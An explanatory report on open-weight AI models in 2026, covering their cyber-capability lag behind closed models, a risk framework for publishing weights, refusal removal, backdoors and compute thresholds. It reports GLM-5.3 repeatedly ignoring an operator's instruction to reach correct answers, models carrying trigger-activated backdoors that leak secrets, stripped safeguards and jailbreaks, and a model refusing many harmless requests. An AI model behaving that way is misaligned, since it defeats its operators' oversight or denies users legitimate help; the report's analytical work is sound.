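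The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a vulnerability, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with up to ten years and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one).

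GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI has 96 such tasks, but used 70 so that it could compare the results with those of earlier models. When it ran all 96 with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. This makes it less likely that the result was due to the choice of tasks or the token limit.

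The second part was closer to a real attack. AISI uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks with vulnerabilities that an attacker has to exploit in sequence. One, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

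GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier in cyber capabilities even when it was new.

The study's main estimate, based on these results, is a lag of 4 to 7 months. That range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was more than seven months behind on the simulated network. AISI contrasts the new estimate with the lag of 6 to 10 months it had measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag narrowed most clearly on the short tasks, where the two new models were only four and five months behind.

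AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model could fix the second problem without any change to the model itself.

The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, using all 100 million tokens in one attempt on the network would have cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI did not use the developers' services for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have been different.

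An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but not when the model always gets stuck in the same place. Measuring the gap in months ignores price, so it may understate what a patient attacker can do with a slightly weaker model.

Refusals hardly hindered AISI's testing of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model sometimes declined tasks, mostly those involving reverse engineering, but the testers retried until it complied.

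AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its set-up to get their best performance. It also warns against applying its findings to other abilities, such as biology. Perhaps the most important limit is that the study can't show whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in cyber ability as quickly as they matched earlier models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before those jumps.

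CAISI had run its own tests on GLM-5.2 and found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which gives the same four-month lag. It estimated a six-month lag in overall capability. The agreement on cyber ability is reassuring because the two institutes used largely different benchmarks.

### Kimi K3 after the jump

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, which let them see whether an open-weight developer could match the spring's advances. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, before the planned release of the weights, found the model clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models.

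One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a known vulnerability and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for milestones such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't have access to. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

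| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US closed models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76 percent figure and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's news report on the tests, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. None of Kimi K3's attacks gave it full control. Its 32 percent score includes partial credit, so it is not the share of attacks that worked.

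On the simulated network, though, Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded from this that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The Last Ones is easier than most real networks in some respects, since nobody defends it, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers made sure a route through it exists.

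*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports similar findings. On a set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved none, Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks. On a harder set, it made progress but had no verified successes.

The joint assessment is preliminary and draws on narrower evidence than the British study. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only a small selection of tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while they had results from several benchmarks for the other models.

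They also tested the American models with their external filters switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. The public can't use the models in that state. Kimi K3's own safeguards, however, did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The comparison with unfiltered models is the right one for a defender who wants to know what may be public next year. An attacker choosing a tool today would compare Kimi K3 with the filtered versions, and that difference may be much smaller.

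The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking could be a sign of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, because closed models block most advanced hacking requests. Even if that explanation is wrong, Kimi K3's results show that a model can come close to the frontier overall and stay well behind it in one field, which is a reason not to infer a dangerous ability from a general score.

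### GLM-5.3 and the October estimate

Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 in August were much more striking. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Z.ai tested, only those two did better on ExploitBench. These figures might suggest that the lag had nearly disappeared.

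In October 2026, however, Epoch AI used a cyber version of its index and estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each test covers. An attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit for it. CyberGym tests finding weaknesses. Epoch's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test building exploits. The closed models' lead seems to be larger in building exploits, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

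That jump also makes it hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag narrowed up to June, but Epoch's figure for October is at the upper end of AISI's range. If closed models suddenly gain seven months' worth of ability, open-weight models can keep improving at their usual speed and still take longer to catch up.

How Z.ai made GLM-5.3 may matter more than its exact position. Z.ai writes on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from further training. It reports that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" and that scores on benchmarks for building exploits more than doubled. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights two months earlier, so another group with enough money and skill could in principle have tried something similar. Testing an open-weight model on release day may therefore miss much of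 what people could later train it to do.

Published models that trail the frontier by half a year can also be used for serious attacks. Companies often publish a security fix in their source code before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw it repairs. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Stronger closed models may do this faster or more cheaply, but GLM-5.3's attacks would still work on Firefox users who haven't received the update.

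### Why the estimates differ

Public benchmarks tend to overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI says these models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and suggests that open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. When a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can train on similar questions, or accidentally on the same ones.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public coding benchmark than on a private one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly below the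 older Opus 4.6.

Training towards the public tests is unlikely to be the whole explanation. PortBench is also harder, and harder tests separate models that score close together near the top of easier ones. The size of the effect also depends on the choice of closed model. Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 by 12 points on the public benchmark and by 19 on the private one, a much smaller change than in the other comparison. Still, the gap is wider on the private benchmark in both comparisons, so lag estimates based on public benchmarks are probably too short.

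Unreleased closed models have a similar effect. Epoch can only score a model that has enough public benchmark results, and the leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves for safety or commercial reasons. When they do release a model, the calculation counts from the release date, although the company may have had the capability for months. The true frontier is therefore at least as far ahead as the measured one. This makes little difference to customers, who can't use an unreleased model anyway, but it matters to officials who want to know how long a dangerous capability has existed before it becomes public.

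Limited elicitation, by contrast, biases the official estimates of the lag upwards. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance out of it through better instructions, better tools or more attempts. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems without the instructions that Z.ai recommends, its scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models it tested, but an attacker with a particular goal might well do so.

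An open-weight model's score also depends on who runs it, because mistakes in loading or configuring the model can make it look worse than it is. CAISI guarded against this by downloading GLM-5.2 to its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. Even so, two official evaluations a few weeks apart gave GLM-5.2 about 21 and 24 percent on the same ExploitBench tasks. Three points is a small difference, but when several closed models have similar scores, it can change which of them the open model is said to match.

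There is no single correct figure for how far published models lag the frontier, which makes it hard to apply the exemption in the EU's Code of Practice for models inferior to a public one. GLM-5.2 had roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but Opus 4.6 was still ahead on the simulated network. Even an official who considered only hacking ability would have to decide which test to rely on.

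### Strong models that Meta and Alibaba kept closed

The lag also depends on which developers choose to publish their weights. Meta, with its Llama models, was once the most prominent open-weight developer among the large American companies. In April 2026 it released a stronger model, Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API.

Muse Spark has 155.1 points, more than Kimi K2.6. The first closed models to reach that level were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on February 5. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights on April 8, the lag between open and closed models on that day would have been about two months by the simple calculation. It was longer because Meta chose not to publish them.

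Alibaba has moved less sharply toward closed models. It publishes many of its Qwen models, but Epoch lists Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (spring 2026) as API-only. Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025, so this looks more like a long-standing practice than a recent change in policy. Keeping these models closed has also affected the lag less. Qwen3-Max scored about a point lower than an open-weight Qwen3 model that Alibaba had published two months earlier, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored lower than Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published within three weeks.

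The two cases suggest that when one company stays closed, the lag grows only until another developer publishes something as good. The open-weight frontier would stop advancing only if Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and any others at a similar level all held back their best models at the same time. Z.ai, at least, is willing to wait, as it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing before publishing them.

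## What can a developer no longer do once the weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer screen users, monitor requests or correct a fault for everyone at once. The model still behaves as it was trained to, for example by refusing dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can usually remove this behaviour with further training. The developer's decisions before release therefore matter far more than anything it does afterwards.

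In November 2026, Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, issued the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a detailed guide for developers of open-weight models close to the frontier. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) went stage by stage through a general set of procedures that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Lab. Where a procedure relied on the developer controlling access, monitoring use or rolling back a release, they looked for one that didn't.

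### What breaks at each stage

| Stage | What a developer in control can do | What Tse and colleagues propose for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Watch real use for signs of abuse | Work out in advance how publication adds to misuse and accidents |
| Set thresholds | Accept more dangerous ability, because filters and limits on access absorb some of the risk | Treat a lower level of ability as dangerous |
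| Analyse risk | Test the one system that customers will use, then monitor it | Test the worst versions that outsiders could make, then look for indirect signs of misuse |
| Decide on release | Release a moderately risky model with restrictions on its use | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Reduce risk | Check users' identities, filter requests and oversee deployment | Filter the training data, make safeguards harder to remove and ask hosting sites to add controls |
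| Govern | Rely on its own committees and lines of responsibility | Keep those, and add similar arrangements at the companies that adapt, host or deploy the model |

Some of the risks of publishing weights don't involve anyone with bad intentions. A company can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. If many products share one published model, a flaw in it turns up in all of them. A hosted service can put a hidden marker in the text or images it generates so that others can recognise them as AI-made, but someone running a private copy can leave the marker out.

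Tse and colleagues leave systemic risks and loss of control, meaning cases where an AI system escapes the direction of the people responsible for it, off their list of risks. They say there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing a model's weights makes either worse than releasing the model through a closed service, and they promise to add them if such evidence appears. Despite the omission, a model can fail their release test by crossing the general framework's limits on loss of control.

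Their reason may be a fair summary of the evidence, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of their argument. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could quarantine the model responsible, which the developer of a published model couldn't have done. Publication may not make a model more likely to misbehave, but it probably makes misbehaviour harder to stop. Reflection, which released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, did include loss of control in its safety assessment, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

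Z.ai has an obvious interest in a framework that leaves room for publishing frontier models, and its co-authors cite its release of GLM-5.3 as an example to follow. But their account of what a developer loses is more credible because Z.ai would benefit from playing the losses down. The framework is also a change for Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 in June without a published safety framework, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported.

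### Lower thresholds for open models

A company that hosts its model can set a fairly high threshold for how capable the model must be before it counts as dangerous, because the company's filters can block misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for an open-weight model, since anyone can remove the filters.

To decide how cautious to be, they ask developers to weigh four things:

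- the deployment environment, which means where people use the model and under what oversight
- the threat source, which means who or what might cause harm with it
- the enabling capability, which means what the model can do without its safeguards
- societal resilience, which means how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A release crosses the threshold when the combined danger from the environment, the threat source and the capability exceeds what society can absorb. The same model might therefore be unacceptable to publish one year and acceptable the next, if hospitals and power companies have improved their defences in the meantime. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but people in every country can download a published model, so a cautious developer would presumably have to consider the least prepared country.

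Publishing a weaker model's weights can be riskier than selling access to a stronger model. Suppose a developer decides that no outsider should be able to get a score above 50 from its models on a test of some dangerous skill. Its hosted model can score 70, but filters and refusals hold customers to 30, so the developer keeps selling access. An older model scores only 40, but if the developer published its weights, a skilled team could fine-tune it on specialist material until it scored 55. By its own standard, the developer shouldn't publish those weights.

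The example assumes a skilled team, but most people who download a model don't have one. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. A developer that hosts its model can try to exclude some of these groups, but it can no longer do so once the weights are published. The groups can also help one another. For example, an ordinary user can download a version of the model from which a professional team has already removed the safeguards.

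They also suggest that thresholds for open models could rise over time as outside researchers find flaws and help fix them. That would depend on people installing the fixes, which they acknowledge nobody can guarantee.

The proposal doesn't include a figure for how much lower the threshold should be. Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment", which gives a developer a lot of room to reach the answer it wants. They could hardly have calculated a general figure from current evidence, because it would depend on how much ability fine-tuning can add to a particular model, which a developer can only estimate by fine-tuning that model.

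### Testing what outsiders could make

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025, for additional safety testing. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, it then fine-tuned the model before the release to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. Tse and colleagues cite this work, which covered biology and hacking, as an example of how to estimate the risk that tampering adds. The developer compares the altered versions with other open and closed models to learn what its own release would change.

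Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on biology questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Published models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models on this test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Accounts of the study's conclusion differ in emphasis. Zhang writes that OpenAI found the release could add new biological capabilities. Özcan and colleagues write that OpenAI judged gpt-oss not to be "substantially" more dangerous than existing models and released it. Both accounts can be true if the added capability was small, as the scores of the other published models suggest.

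Each developer compares its new model with those already released, so a series of releases could each add a small, seemingly acceptable risk but together raise the risk a great deal. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Özcan and colleagues object more generally that OpenAI was measuring against a changing baseline, using its own framework and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

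Tampering tests are still a clear improvement on ordinary ones, which only send requests to an unmodified model and so show the least that an attacker could get out of it. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, starting before training. They cite evidence that this gap grows as models get larger, so a developer that trains a larger model will depend more on its safeguards.

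The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on the same base model shows that even a careful test can miss what people will later get a model to do. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer materially changes a model's training or tools, but a developer doesn't know when a stranger has made such a change to a published model.

Outside testing often finishes too late to influence the release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment three weeks later, on July 8. Tse and colleagues propose giving auditors full access to the weights before release.

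After release, developers can look for indirect evidence of how people use the weights. A company that also runs a hosted version can see how people try to abuse it, and may infer that others are doing the same with downloaded copies. It can also search public sites for altered versions, or build a "fingerprint" into the weights to help identify later copies. Tse and colleagues say these methods don't make up for the visibility developers lose. Somebody who keeps an altered model private and uses it quietly would probably go undetected by all of them.

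### The restrictions that end on publication

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones based on test results. A developer can publish a green model in full if the risk is acceptable even for versions without safeguards, and should suspend the release of a red one. A yellow model is tolerable only with extra protection, which usually consists of identity checks, filters and oversight of customers. The procedures for closed models fail most clearly here, because a developer can no longer enforce these protections once the weights are published.

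Tse and colleagues suggest several alternatives to full publication for models in the yellow zone. A developer could open access gradually, let approved researchers examine the model, allow downloads only for approved users, or offer a hosted version while it decides about the weights. These options all keep the weights from the general public, at least for a while, so none of them helps after full publication. If new evidence then moves the model into the red zone, the developer can't suspend the release, and Tse and colleagues can offer only responses by the wider community.

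Restricting access before publishing the weights can still help, especially if others use the time to prepare. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights last. Axios reported that the weights were delayed by two weeks. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities.

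Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published after those two weeks, on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. The model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the attacks at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. The delay may have helped the security partners prepare, but it can't have given GLM-5.3 dependable refusals.

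### How well refusals hold up

GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it in offensive hacking and in areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, The Next Web reports. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, but this hardly hindered them.

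*BioTIER* (2026) measured how often 52 models refused high-risk biology requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, refused 96.4 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused only 5.6 percent of the time. But the older Claude Sonnet 4, also closed, refused just 28.1 percent of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1 percent. The study attributes the difference between the Claude models to Anthropic concentrating its strongest protections on its most capable models. The results therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into refusals, and they don't show that open-weight models must comply with everything.

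An open-weight developer can also train its model to refuse. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or steers away from harmful requests 88.9 percent of the time and answers 81.5 percent of harmless ones. A model that turns down almost one harmless request in five will annoy many customers. Some might alter the model for that reason alone, and weaken its resistance to harmful requests as well.

High refusal rates describe the model as the developer published it. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resisted manipulative prompts, but notes that, whatever the results, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of further training undid a model's safety training.

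People routinely remove the refusals from open-weight models. By September 2025, Özcan and colleagues had found thousands of these "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, which was then only weeks old. Many of the people downloading them may just be tired of unnecessary refusals, and the number of versions doesn't measure harm. But an attacker may be able to download a model that someone else has already altered.

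*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while the model continued to perform most of its normal tasks. Removing refusals might be a smaller concern if it also ruined the model. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the result, but CAISI and Z.ai's own co-authors also accept that people can remove such safeguards.

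Defenders of open weights reply that closed models have weak safeguards too. When the non-profit FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Tse and colleagues add that customers can sometimes override a closed model's refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning service. This is a good argument against assuming that a closed model is safe, but its developer can still repair the fault once it learns of it.

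Some also argue that refusals protect attackers rather than defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents after closed models blocked its requests. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, says the systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both seem right about the organisations they have in mind. A technology company with its own security team can start using a new open-weight model almost immediately, while a hospital may wait months for a supplier to do it.

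### Building protection into the weights

Because refusals can be removed, a developer might try to protect a model by limiting the knowledge it contains. One approach, "unlearning", is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but so far it has tended to hide the knowledge instead. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which researchers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the erased subject.

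Other researchers try to train models so that removing the safeguards would take an effort closer to training the model from scratch. If they succeeded, few attackers would have the resources to do it. But attackers can often defeat current methods with a few steps of fine-tuning, and some tests of these methods make them look more durable than they are. The International AI Safety Report calls the work promising but says that robust protection has been hard to achieve.

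Filtering the training data works best. The developer removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it and an attacker has nothing to recover. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, including *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched after training. They also did no worse on unrelated tasks.

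Filtering has its own weaknesses. An attacker who already has the missing information can supply it in a prompt or through a search tool, and the model may be able to use it. Researchers also can't yet reliably tell which training material produces which ability, so a developer could remove a lot of text and leave the dangerous skill intact. Finally, a developer has to filter before it knows how capable the model will be, and if it finds a problem afterwards, it would have to repeat the most expensive part of training.

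Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Making a biological weapon requires specialised knowledge that most users never need, so a developer can leave much of it out without harming the product. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which companies such as Z.ai and Reflection train their models for because customers want it. A model that can repair a program can often find ways to break it too. A developer could still filter out collections of ready-made attacks, but a strong programming model might work out many of them anyway.

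Two more ambitious ideas would let a developer publish most of a model and keep some control over the rest. Researchers have trained models with particular abilities in separate modules, which the developer could withhold at release, though only at small scale. Others propose encrypting the weights so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step, but nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. If it worked, users would again need someone's permission to run the model, which would remove part of the appeal of open weights.

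### Who takes over the safeguards

Until such methods work, the people who run a published model have to provide most of the protection. In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn companies that the original provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others have the weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports their advice to add input filters, access limits, human oversight and other controls that a company can update quickly. Companies can also use ready-made tools, such as an open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

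Tse and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can switch such tools off, but still recommend them because they can prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated attackers. A hospital that uses an open-weight model to summarise records, for example, has good reason to leave its filters on.

The operator also has to watch for a model that ignores its instructions. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. The developer of a hosted model may notice this kind of behavior across thousands of customers and correct it. A company running its own copy sees only its own logs and may not be looking for the problem.

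The company may also have an altered copy of the developer's model, since someone can change a model and post it again under the same name. The security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model from Alibaba, and the altered model gave away a project's passwords and keys when given a particular trigger. In another experiment, researchers planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a change, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

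Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to check where a model came from before they test how it behaves. A developer can cryptographically sign a model's files so that anyone can confirm a download matches the original. Signing is one of the few protections that still work after publication. It helps honest users avoid tampered copies, but it doesn't stop an attacker who wants one.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face have more influence over attackers, since most copies pass through them. Tse and colleagues suggest that these sites could check users' identities and monitor how people use the models they host. But the rules attached to a model don't reliably carry over when someone modifies it and uploads it again.

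### How much hardware an attacker needs

Some people still can't afford to run a large model. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs 1.4 terabytes of memory for its weights alone. Holding them takes at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes more memory still. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with roughly 120 billion parameters, needs about 60 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on one of these chips.

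Storing the weights at lower precision greatly reduces the number of chips needed to hold them. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives the size of the published files as 1.51 terabytes, or 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits each, the same parameters would take up about 377 gigabytes and need five chips instead of 19. This compression can make the model less accurate, but an attacker may accept that loss.

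Many recent models also use only a small share of their parameters to process each token. Beam, for example, uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters, less than 5 percent. This design greatly reduces computation but doesn't reduce memory in the same way, because different tokens use different parameters and all of them have to be available.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who have the machines and expertise to run and fine-tune them. That seems right for fine-tuning, which usually takes more memory and skill than running a finished model. It is less convincing for people who only want to use a version that somebody else has altered, because they can rent 18 chips by the hour instead of buying them.

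The barrier therefore stops a person who has only an ordinary home computer and no money, or who doesn't know how to set up a rented machine. It might slow a small criminal group, but it would hardly affect a government or a well-funded gang. It also doesn't protect against smaller models that are good enough for the job. Anthropic found that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash could combine two publicly known browser flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

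Renting a published model, or the machines to run it on, does involve another company. A company that offers the model as a service can screen requests much as the original developer would. One that only rents out machines sees much less of what its customers do, but it could at least ask who they are.

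## Do the rules reach the developers who publish weights?

Rules on open-weight models have to bind developers before release, when their decisions matter most, but few do. The leading Chinese open-weight models were trained with too little computation to count as frontier models under California law. The EU's rules cover more of these models, but the EU would struggle to enforce a decision against a company with no business or assets in Europe.

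### Models below the threshold

Legislators wanted to identify frontier models without waiting for test results, so they set thresholds for training computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and includes the developer's later fine-tuning in the count.

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

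training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or about 3.8 × 10^25.

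The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for other models and includes Epoch's confidence labels. The row for the largest Chinese models comes from ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a newsletter analysis that also cites Epoch.

| Model | Training operations | Epoch's label | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 42% | 4.2% |
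| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 49% | 4.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 58% | 5.8% |
| Largest Chinese models, October 2026 | about 2 × 10^25 | – | 200% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 3.8 × 10^25 | – | 380% | 38% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 660% | 66% |
| Grok 4 (closed) | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 5,000% | 500% |

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had an estimated training compute above 10^26 operations as of October 20, 2026. If Epoch's figure for the largest Chinese models includes Kimi K3, that model used at most about twice the EU's compute threshold, or a fifth of California's.

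These estimates could be far off without changing the result for California. DeepSeek-V3.2 would cross California's threshold only if Epoch's figure were 24 times too low. It would cross the EU's threshold if the figure were 2.4 times too low, and Kimi K2.5 would if its figure were 1.7 times too low, so the status of both models under EU law is much less certain. GPT-5's status in California is also uncertain, because a similarly small error could change the result. If Epoch is right, GPT-5, one of the best-known closed models of 2025, was not a frontier model under SB 53, although OpenAI may still count as a frontier developer because of another model.

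The thresholds matter more because models trained with little computation can still be strong. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on Epoch's capabilities index and Grok 4 scores 147.4, although Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation to train by these estimates. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 still took more than eight times as much. GPT-4, from March 2023, took five times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scores about 20 points lower.

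Part of the explanation is the design, also used in Beam, in which only a small share of the parameters work on each token. A model like Beam, which uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters per token, could train on about 71 trillion tokens before it reached the EU threshold. If it used all of them, it would reach the threshold after 3.3 trillion tokens. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than American developers, so they have a strong reason to choose a design that needs less compute, regardless of the law.

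*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, points out that a model can also improve by spending more computation on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, though it probably took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Legislators would also have to decide what computation to count when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, or restarts a failed training run halfway through, and each choice gives companies a way to stay just under the threshold.

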